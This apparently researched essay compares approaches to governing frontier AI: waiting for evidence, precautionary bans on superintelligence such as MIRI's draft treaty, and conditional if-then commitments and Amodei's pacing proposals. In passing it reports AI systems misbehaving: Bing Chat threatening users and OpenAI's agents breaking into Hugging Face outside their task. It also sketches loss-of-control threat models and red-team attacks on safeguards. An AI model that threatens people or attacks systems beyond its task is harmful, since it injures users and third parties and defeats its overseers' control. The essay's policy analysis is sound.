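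The argument is that a leading state would certainly give up its lead to reduce a danger that nobody has shown to exist. It would lose the most if it slowed down alone. If two states are four months apart and both stop for a year, they are still four months apart when they resume. To reject a mutual limit on these grounds, the leading state needs a further reason, such as an expectation that its rival will cheat undetected or that its own lead would otherwise grow. Undetected cheating is a serious worry, since experts expect monitoring between rival powers to be very difficult, but it is a problem of verification that better evidence about AI's dangers wouldn't remove.

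China's president, Xi Jinping, has called for more cooperation. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". His call for cooperation doesn't establish that China would accept limits on its own developers.

The administration and the Princeton researchers both dislike central control, but their arguments differ. Narayanan and Kapoor want to find out how large the risks are, and they list more international cooperation among the things governments need. Trump has likened the fear that AI will kill everyone to a hoax, a judgment about the danger that gives no reason to gather more evidence. His government's actions have been more mixed. It has agreed to a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and has signed a voluntary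 safety accord with companies.

### What supporters would build now

Supporters of the evidence-first view want governments to do quite a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that officials judge every AI policy partly by how much it would teach them. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani, another AI policy researcher, announced a research organisation to study self-improving AI, the pace of adoption and the obstacles to it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience "must become central".

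Incident reporting is probably the easiest place to start. A workable scheme has to specify who reports, what counts as an incident and who receives the reports. The EU already has a reporting duty, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, finds important limits in it. To illustrate the danger of underreporting, LawAI cites a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal that came to light only later.

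Governments also need to be able to test models themselves. *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, a summary by the Indian news agency IANS of another outlet's analysis, warns that without this capacity Washington will depend on assurances from the companies it is supposed to check. Outside researchers could do some of the testing, but it involves trying to defeat models' safeguards, which many developers' terms of use forbid. Supporters would therefore give good-faith researchers legal protection. They would also require developers to publish their safety practices and test results, protect whistleblowers, and monitor what happens after release.

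Shared research could include more adversarial collaborations like the one in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such collaborations, even though they expect the two camps to persist.

Someone who doesn't believe in slow adoption can still want much the same institutions. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal that LawAI also presents on its site, assumes a real possibility that within ten years AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. Because nobody knows what form the change would take, it recommends building government capacity that would be useful in many futures.

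### Who produces the evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that waiting for evidence is not neutral, because the evidence is biased. They first point out that companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are a more recent example.

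Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and past safety is weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% (a one-sided 95% bound).

Casper and colleagues also point to the industry's influence on research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 others argued that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. They compare calls for such a standard with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific doubt to delay regulation.

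A high standard of proof favours inaction even when the evidence is honest. Let $a$ be the cost of restricting something harmless and $b$ the cost of failing to restrict something dangerous. If $p$ is the probability that it is dangerous, restriction is the better choice when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,a, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

A government that demands 95% confidence before imposing a restriction is therefore treating a needless restriction as 19 times as bad as a missed danger. That might be reasonable when the question is whether to ban a useful medicine with mild side effects, but it is hard to defend when the danger is a possible pandemic.

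Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what AI developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They write that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to hurry with process regulation. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of these fully in place, and the United Kingdom and the United States had one each.

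The best reply is that most supporters of the evidence-first view can accept all this. The 2024 article required strong evidence only for highly committal policies. Bommasani has since joined many of the same colleagues in calling for compulsory disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. They themselves cited tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar measures. Biased evidence is a good reason to fund independent testing, but it doesn't establish which models states should limit or at what level.

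The tobacco comparison is also imperfect. Cigarette companies denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of several AI companies have asked for a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismiss such warnings as overblown or self-serving. Companies might exaggerate a danger to win rules that burden smaller rivals, or play it down to avoid rules altogether. Independent evidence would help in either case.

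The reply depends on governments collecting that evidence. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety research, which both camps support. They blame a political system with too many points at which someone can block a decision, and they concede that resilience needs more institutions to cooperate than restriction does. Postponing a treaty will not give governments the knowledge they are waiting for until they pay for the testing and require the reports.

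## The case for acting before the evidence is in

Supporters of early action also want governments to pay for more testing, but they would not wait for the results before limiting the most advanced AI. Their strongest proposals concern superintelligence (AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), which researchers cannot test because it does not exist yet.

### From uncertainty to a regime

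The argument begins with how bad and how permanent the harm could be. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think humanity could probably survive the catastrophes that people might cause with AI, such as wars or engineered diseases. They worry more about AI systems that could permanently disempower people, because nobody could then undo the mistake.

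Supporters add that nobody can show the probability to be negligible. Scher and colleagues use a figure of about 10%, and point out that governments strictly control the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The surveys behind such figures are shaky, but the argument can manage with less. Suppose a government can't decide between the final medians in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried group. If it gives the worried group's estimate a weight of $w$, its own probability is

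$$p = 0.20\,w + 0.0012\,(1-w).$$

This passes 1% once $w$ is above about 4.4%. To reject a measure that is certain to work and costs a hundredth of the loss, a government would therefore have to be more than 95% sure that the sceptics were right. In this sense, uncertainty is a reason to act. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that neither estimate deserves any weight.

Proof of the danger may also not come until the harm has happened. In 1991 Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, told climate negotiators that small island states could not wait for proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin, Boute and Ramsden apply his reasoning to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Scher and colleagues give a more practical reason to act early. Before a dangerous model exists, governments need to control only training. Afterwards they would also have to control everyone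 who runs the model, which would take much more intrusive inspection. Each year of delay also increases the number of AI chips that inspectors would have to find.

Finally, a state can't protect itself by restraining only its own companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

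These steps give states a reason to act together, but they don't show that states should adopt a ban. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It identifies two further claims that the argument needs but that Yudkowsky and Soares defend far less fully: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that states must adopt it now. Someone can accept the urgency and still want something milder. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), for example, António Guterres's call not to wait was a call for shared rules.

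### Precaution in international law

The precautionary principle is a legal form of this argument. Governments adopted its best-known version in 1992 as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for delaying cost-effective steps to protect the environment. Under Article 3.3 of the UN climate convention, also from 1992, parties "should take precautionary measures" against climate change, and those measures should also be cost-effective.

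Under both texts, scientific disagreement alone isn't a good enough reason to delay, but a government may still decline to act because a measure costs too much or won't work. Neither text specifies which measure to take. The declaration is also not binding, and the convention, which is binding, uses the weaker word "should".

Lawyers disagree about what precaution requires, and Druzin and colleagues collect rulings that support different answers. At a minimum, precaution permits regulation. In disputes over hormones in meat and over asbestos, the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted that governments may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A state that restricted AI products could use this reasoning to defend itself against a trade complaint.

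Other rulings treat precaution as a duty. In a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' general obligation of due diligence. It found that this obligation applies once there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient.

The most demanding version of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to start a hazardous activity must first show that it is safe. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature took this position in 1982. But in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach might be relevant but did not by itself reverse the burden.

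### A duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI, even if they never sign a treaty on it. They note that precaution has spread from environmental agreements to agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and conclude that it is now a general principle of international law. They think AI meets the threshold of serious or irreversible damage because many leading researchers fear such damage.

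They then turn to the right to life, partly because human rights law has courts and committees that can hear complaints. The right binds states, not companies, but a state must also protect people from threats that others create. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee stated that this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", including ones that never cause a death. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes, and expects governments to license and supervise them. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for serious environmental harm that activities on their territory cause abroad. Together, these interpretations would oblige a state to license and supervise its AI developers to protect people everywhere.

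The claim that precaution is general law is the weakest part of this derivation. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary principle. The 2011 advisory opinion identified only "a trend" towards customary status. In 2024 the same tribunal told states that they must apply precaution to greenhouse gases, but it was interpreting their obligations on marine pollution. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has argued that precaution in general international law covers only the environment. A court would have no precedent for applying it to AI.

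The human rights rulings also support early action less than they appear to. Judges knew how a reservoir or a waste site could kill people, and the uncertainty was about whether and when it would. With superintelligence, experts dispute the mechanism itself. The Human Rights Committee explicitly endorsed precaution only for environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, it considered a threat to Torres Strait islanders from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead but did not find that Australia had violated their right to life.

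These sources probably support a modest duty to investigate, since a government with a frontier developer on its territory has plausible indications of danger and would struggle to justify ignoring them. A duty to stop anyone from training a model is much harder to derive. Human rights courts leave states a good deal of choice over how to meet their duties, and Druzin and colleagues do not say what form the regulation should take. The closest precedent for cooperation between states has more in common with incident reporting than with a ban. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant and to work out ways of dealing with them.

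### Two proposals to prohibit superintelligence

States can also create a new legal duty. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a short Statement on Superintelligence that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the American political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories, who span an unusually wide political range. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

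The statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* makes lifting the ban conditional on both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

Under the first condition, scientific disagreement is a reason to keep the ban, whereas people who want to gather evidence first treat it as a reason not to impose one. But the statement doesn't specify whose agreement counts or how much agreement makes a consensus. The two sides of the 2023 collaboration barely changed their views after eight weeks of argument, so consensus could take decades. While the ban holds, the evidence would also have to come from theory or from weaker systems, and results from weaker systems carry over poorly to stronger ones. Supporters of the ban can fairly answer that this is why nobody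 should build a superintelligence yet.

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is far more detailed. It would commit states not to develop superintelligence. Because nobody knows how close superintelligence is, it would also commit them not to permit activities that materially advance towards it. The main limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

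| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ | No approval or monitoring |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Approval beforehand, monitoring during the run |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so nobody could train an equivalent model the same way. People could keep using existing models, and an international technical body could authorise exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

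The draft also requires anyone with computing power above that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a monitored facility. Each H100 performs up to $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. If a hidden cluster of 16 ran at half its maximum speed, reaching the prohibited level would take

$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.5 \times 16 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

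or about four years. The same cluster could reach $10^{22}$ operations in about two weeks, so the draft does much more to stop large secret projects than small ones.

Critics of early treaties point out that better methods would weaken any fixed limit on computing power. The draft tries to solve this by letting the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China, the founding members of the governing council, would have to approve the change. States would also ban research into more powerful general methods. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think they are necessary because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

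If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft agreement would allow states to sabotage or bomb a data centre to prevent superintelligence, even in a country that had never signed. Scher and colleagues treat this as a last resort. They also admit that the agreement would forgo useful AI, create opportunities for authoritarian abuse and give up the American lead, and that the political will for it does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. The full halt might last decades, until researchers had shown for years that they could make AI systems act as people intend.

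### Who has to prove what

A government normally needs some evidence of danger before it stops a company from doing something. Both proposals reverse this. The statement's ban would remain until scientists agree that development would be safe. Under MIRI's draft, a developer planning a training run in the middle band would have to hand over its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Either country's inspectors could refuse without proving that the model was dangerous. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence.

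Judge Christopher Weeramantry gave a good argument for reversing the burden of proof in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests. The party that creates a threat often holds most of the information about it, as AI developers do. Today a company can withhold an unfavorable result and release its model anyway. If it needed permission, it would not be allowed to release the model if it stayed silent. Developers would still produce much of the evidence, though, and they would have an even stronger motive to make it look reassuring.

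A lot depends on the standard of proof. Druzin and colleagues would keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects "are fully understood", a test that no current chatbot could pass. A more workable rule would require a stated level of confidence. The calculation that exposed the bias in demanding 95% proof of danger also applies to this rule. An authority that approves a model only when it is 99% sure the model is safe treats a missed danger as 99 times as bad as a needless refusal. That ratio could easily be too low for a superintelligence, though it would be far too high for a translation tool.

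Any reversal of the burden of proof therefore has to define which systems it covers. Scher and colleagues would prefer to define them by what a model can do, but nobody can predict that confidently before training, so they use computing power, which inspectors can measure. They call their specific numbers guesses. Since the International Court of Justice has declined to infer a reversal from precaution alone, states would have to write one into a treaty, as they did in a 1992 convention on the North-East Atlantic. It required any state that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea to report studies showing that the dumping would be harmless.

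### Sunstein's objection and the cost of delay

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle threatens to be paralysing, because regulation and inaction both carry risks and the principle therefore forbids both. Critics of AI regulation have adopted this argument, saying that a ban might prevent a catastrophe but might also delay a cure for cancer. The law professor John McGinnis considers the benefits of AI certain and the existential risk speculative.

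A rough calculation shows what this objection can and can't do. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths and that a ban would delay it by ten years. The delay would cost 60 million lives. In a world of 8 billion people, the ban would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than

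$$\frac{60 \text{ million}}{8 \text{ billion}} = 0.75\%.$$

On these figures, the sceptics from the 2023 collaboration should oppose the ban, because they put the total risk at only 0.12%. The worried group, who put it at 20%, should support the ban if it would lower the risk by even one percentage point. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for the ban, while allowing for the chance that it fails, or that enforcing it starts a war, would weaken it.

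Sunstein himself makes an exception for catastrophes. Under his Anti-Catastrophe Principle, he accepts a large margin of safety when people face a potentially catastrophic risk "to which probabilities cannot be assigned". Druzin and colleagues conclude that this principle supports regulating AI. If they are right, opponents of regulation cannot easily object that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to use, because that is when Sunstein would relax the demand for evidence.

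But he also wants regulators to choose the least costly means, and it is far from obvious that a halt lasting decades qualifies. Kapoor and Narayanan would strengthen society's defences instead. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and that even where defenders eventually win, attackers may succeed first. This is a good reason not to rely on defences alone, but it doesn't rule out measures between better defences and a global halt, such as licensing. Scher and colleagues' case against those measures rests on the claim that regulators don't know how to make a superintelligence safe either.

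### Very small probabilities

If a possible loss is large enough, multiplying it by any probability above zero can justify almost any measure to prevent it. The same reasoning would support a vast programme against every disaster anyone can imagine. It could even support building superintelligence as fast as possible, in case humanity needs it to survive some other threat. Governments can't use this reasoning to choose a policy, because it supports opposite ones.

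This objection works against careless versions of the case. Druzin and colleagues, for example, write that experts generally agree the risk is "non-zero", but nearly any imaginable danger carries a non-zero risk. The legal tests are stricter, since "plausible indications" excludes dangers that are merely conceivable.

That objection is much weaker against an argument that starts from a 10% risk. Even the sceptics' 0.12% isn't tiny by public safety standards, because with 8 billion lives at stake it means an expected loss of about 10 million. The greater difficulty is knowing how much of the risk a treaty would remove. Scher and colleagues concede that it's hard to predict how well their enforcement measures would work.

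### States that cheat

A ban could also let a state that ignores it get ahead of the states that obey it. To guard against this, MIRI's draft relies on inspections and on the difficulty of hiding the thousands of expensive chips that frontier training needs. Supporters also argue that cheating would not be worthwhile.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing increases the danger even to the winner. They therefore reject the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would prefer that everyone held back but does better by racing, whatever the others do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list three ways for a racing state to lose: a rival overtakes it, the race starts a war, or people lose control of the AI. They add that China does not yet appear determined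 to race to superintelligence.

No well-informed government would want a secret project that would probably end in loss of control, but this deters cheating only among states that already agree the danger is serious. Governments disagree about how likely loss of control is, as experts do, and a government that puts the risk at 0.12% could still decide that cheating is well worth it.

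## The case for agreeing now on rules that later evidence triggers

A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and one that puts it at 20% will not agree on a ban. They might still agree that nobody should release a model once tests show it can guide a beginner through making a deadly virus, and they could promise this in advance through a conditional commitment.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and has since joined Anthropic, presents them as a compromise in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who expect dangerous abilities soon can expect the commitments to bring serious safeguards soon, and those who think such abilities will never arrive can still sign, believing the commitments will require little more than some testing.

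### What the parties still have to agree on

Suppose a government thinks the trigger will occur with probability $q$. If it does, the promised measure brings a benefit $B$ at a cost $C$. Testing costs $k$ whatever happens. The promise is worth making when

$$q\,(B - C) > k.$$

If testing costs little, whether a government should agree to the rule now depends mostly on whether $B$ exceeds $C$ once the danger has appeared. A government that puts $q$ at 5% and one that puts it at 80% can therefore both agree to it.

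They do have to agree about $B$, and the 2023 adversarial collaboration gives some reason to think they could. In that study's example, one worrying result would raise a sceptic's estimate from 1% to 3.37%. If a measure were certain to work and cost 2% of the loss, the sceptic would reject it today but accept it after that result, as a worried expert would. If the measure cost 5% of the loss, they would still disagree about whether to adopt it.

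### One commitment, worked through

A usable commitment has six parts, which the table fills in for biological weapons. Karnofsky suggests the 10% figure for an attacker with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. The other entries are illustrations.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of novices who complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles making a virus, with the model and without it |
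| Threshold | More than 10% succeed with the model, and clearly more than without it |
| Who measures | The developer's national safety institute, with observers from another state |
| Required measure | Keep the model from the public and guard its files against theft |
| Deadline | Before release, or within 30 days if people already use the model |
| Condition for release from the measure | Outside testers spend an agreed number of hours trying to get the dangerous advice, and fail |

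The 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much a rule's wording matters. Four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded, a rate of 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 12.8%, so the true rate could be above or below the 10% threshold. The models would have been restricted under a rule that required testers to rule out a rate of 10% or higher, but not under one that used the best estimate. States have to choose between these rules before the results are known, because afterwards each state will know which rule suits it.

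Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the measure takes effect when a model is near the dangerous level. With a buffer at 5%, the trial would have triggered the measure by a margin of one participant. But 6.6% of the novices without AI also succeeded, so the result would have been wrongly attributed to the models when people can do the same with a search engine and YouTube. The threshold has to include a comparison with a control group.

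A trial like this takes months, so Karnofsky expects developers to rely mostly on quicker tests that are easier than the real task, such as written biology questions. A model that does badly on these tests is probably safe in this respect, but, as the AI researcher Luca Righetti has argued, one that does well may still be harmless. States could agree to run the full trial whenever a model does well on the quick tests, and to hold back the model until the result is in.

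Events can also serve as triggers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The incident would have triggered a rule about agents attacking systems outside their task, but not one that required deaths or large financial losses. For loss of control, triggers based on behaviour are more useful, because by the time damage occurs it may be too late to act.

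### Five proposals compared

Several groups have proposed conditional rules for companies or states. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to crossing an agreed red line. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and adds a conditional treaty of its own. One of those earlier proposals, by Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), is to certify whole countries. Another, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, is for a framework convention, a broad treaty that states fill in later through separate agreements called protocols.

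| Proposal | What triggers action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | A dangerous ability, or signs that it is near | Stronger safeguards, or a pause until they are ready |
| Venice statement | An early-warning level of ability | The developer must convince its government that the model is safe |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Heavy use of computing power, then a finding of unacceptable risk | Audits, then a pause |
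| Trager and colleagues | A state's failure to meet international standards | Certified states restrict trade in AI products with it |
| CIGI | Risk above a "tolerable" level, then above an "unacceptable" one | Development only in a joint international laboratory, then a prohibition |

The Venice proposal is a compromise on the burden of proof. Developers would need to do only limited testing of models below the threshold, but they would have to show that models above it are safe, which supporters of early action want for all advanced systems.

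Scholefield and colleagues rely much more on judgment. They use computing power only to decide which models need an audit. A network of national AI safety institutes would set the threshold, test models during training and decide whether the risk was acceptable. This lets the institutes respond to dangers nobody listed in the treaty, but a sceptical government would not know in advance what it had promised to stop. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review also disagree about the threshold, putting it anywhere from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Researchers suggest revising it anywhere from every couple of months to once a year.

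Trager and colleagues propose a trigger based on whether a country enforces the standards. Governments wouldn't have to agree on how dangerous a given model is, and the threat of losing trade would give countries a reason to enforce the standards. But somebody must already have written good standards.

The framework convention requires the least of states at the start. CIGI lists nine possible protocols, on subjects from sharing benefits to managing global risks. A promise to negotiate a protocol is much weaker than a promise to act, because nothing happens automatically if a worrying result arrives before the relevant protocol exists. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who also favour a framework convention, would therefore list the protocols at the outset, with a timetable for negotiating them.

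In 2024, Karnofsky proposed starting with companies, which would try out voluntary commitments for a year or two. Industry standards and outside audits would follow, and governments would then turn the practices that had worked into law. In a follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) considered which abilities could serve as triggers. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and thought the approach would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination.

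### When a restriction should end

States can also agree on conditions for loosening or ending a restriction. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, found that none of the eight arms-control and environmental agreements he surveyed states the conditions that would end it entirely. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), he imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power used for training, and asks what conditions should allow them to raise the cap.

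He wants a condition for lifting the cap that tracks the real danger, that everyone can verify, that leaves states some freedom and that has worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. A fixed date is trivial to verify, but reaching it is little evidence of safety, and developers could spend the wait preparing to resume at full speed. A period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to verify, but it is weak evidence about what would happen without the cap, and somebody who wanted to keep the cap could stage an accident.

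Finke rates progress in safety research and in society's defences as the condition that best tracks the danger, although it is harder to verify. He describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards. No tester got harmful output in all ten test cases, but several people did within five days after the developers opened the system to the public. The last row of the biology example has the same weakness, because "testers fail" could mean only that they needed more time.

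Under Finke's proposal, the cap would apply from the start and last five years. Nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing it, so a new organisation would propose conditions during that time. If the states couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

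Under Finke's plan, disagreement eventually ends the cap, because an extension requires agreement, whereas under the Statement on Superintelligence, scientific disagreement keeps the prohibition in place. Finke's approach should make it easier for a sceptical state to join. However, a state that wants the cap to lapse need only refuse every condition for five years.

Finke considers limiting abilities directly, for instance by restricting any system that can copy itself without help. Such a rule might not need a separate exit condition, because it would never apply to a harmless system. But he prefers a limit on computing power for now, because nobody has defined the relevant abilities tightly enough to prevent evasion.

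### The calls to build the brakes first

Even a perfect trigger is useless if states cannot carry out the measure it triggers. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from staff of the leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research. More than 1,200 people eventually signed it.

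Because the letter doesn't call for a slowdown, people could sign it without believing it was time to slow down or endorsing any particular account of the risk, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories did disagree. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea.

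Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the letter, and in September he went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on developers to improve their models more slowly now, without halting training, because AI has begun to speed up AI research and because a more capable group of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two would be valuable now because current models show many of the faults that researchers need to study.

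He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- companies give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that others can check whether they keep their promises;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

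Anthropic committed to the first of Amodei's three steps, and OpenAI followed. The third started poorly. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, as The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. A state will see little reciprocity in an agreement whose conditional rules bind everyone if a separate, unconditional rule binds only that state.

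Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, comes closer to a conditional commitment. It proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules on the overall pace. Diario TI's Spanish-language report, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, describes the last two. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to work on its successors, except for safety research. A government agency could also block the training or release of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei does not say what the thresholds should be, although setting them is the hardest part of the task.

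Anthropic adopted a waiting period of its own, but for only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Waiting periods across six generations would add up to

$$6 \times 14 = 84 \text{ days}$$

under Anthropic's rule, and to between 360 and 540 days under the proposed law. The legal version could thus provide roughly the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September, while the voluntary version would provide less than three months. Both totals are probably too high, because developers could keep using their older models for research during the wait.

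Others reject the approach as too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress whose bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI too powerful for people to control.

### Who writes the threshold and who reads the result

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race down. Amodei's November plan partly answers Karpf's objection, since a public agency would set the thresholds and compliance would be compulsory.

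Companies still write most existing thresholds, and they can rewrite them. In 2024, OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. It has since replaced those rules, and in September 2026 it released, with safeguards, GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Because the old rule measured risk after safeguards, outsiders can't be certain whether the release would have broken it. A commitment therefore needs agreed tests for both the model and its safeguards.

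A treaty would not remove the conflict of interest. Scholefield and colleagues note that a national institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own country. Each institute would then judge its own country's leading companies, and other states would have to accept its findings. Embedded evaluators could help, but thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

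Honest measurement can also leave it unclear whether a threshold has been met, as the "cannot rule out" findings of several developers show. In a newer case, about AI research itself, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose writer works at OpenAI. When METR's report on the company followed a few days later, sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. Because the definition requires AI to be the cause, everyone could accept that progress had sped up and still dispute whether the threshold had been met.

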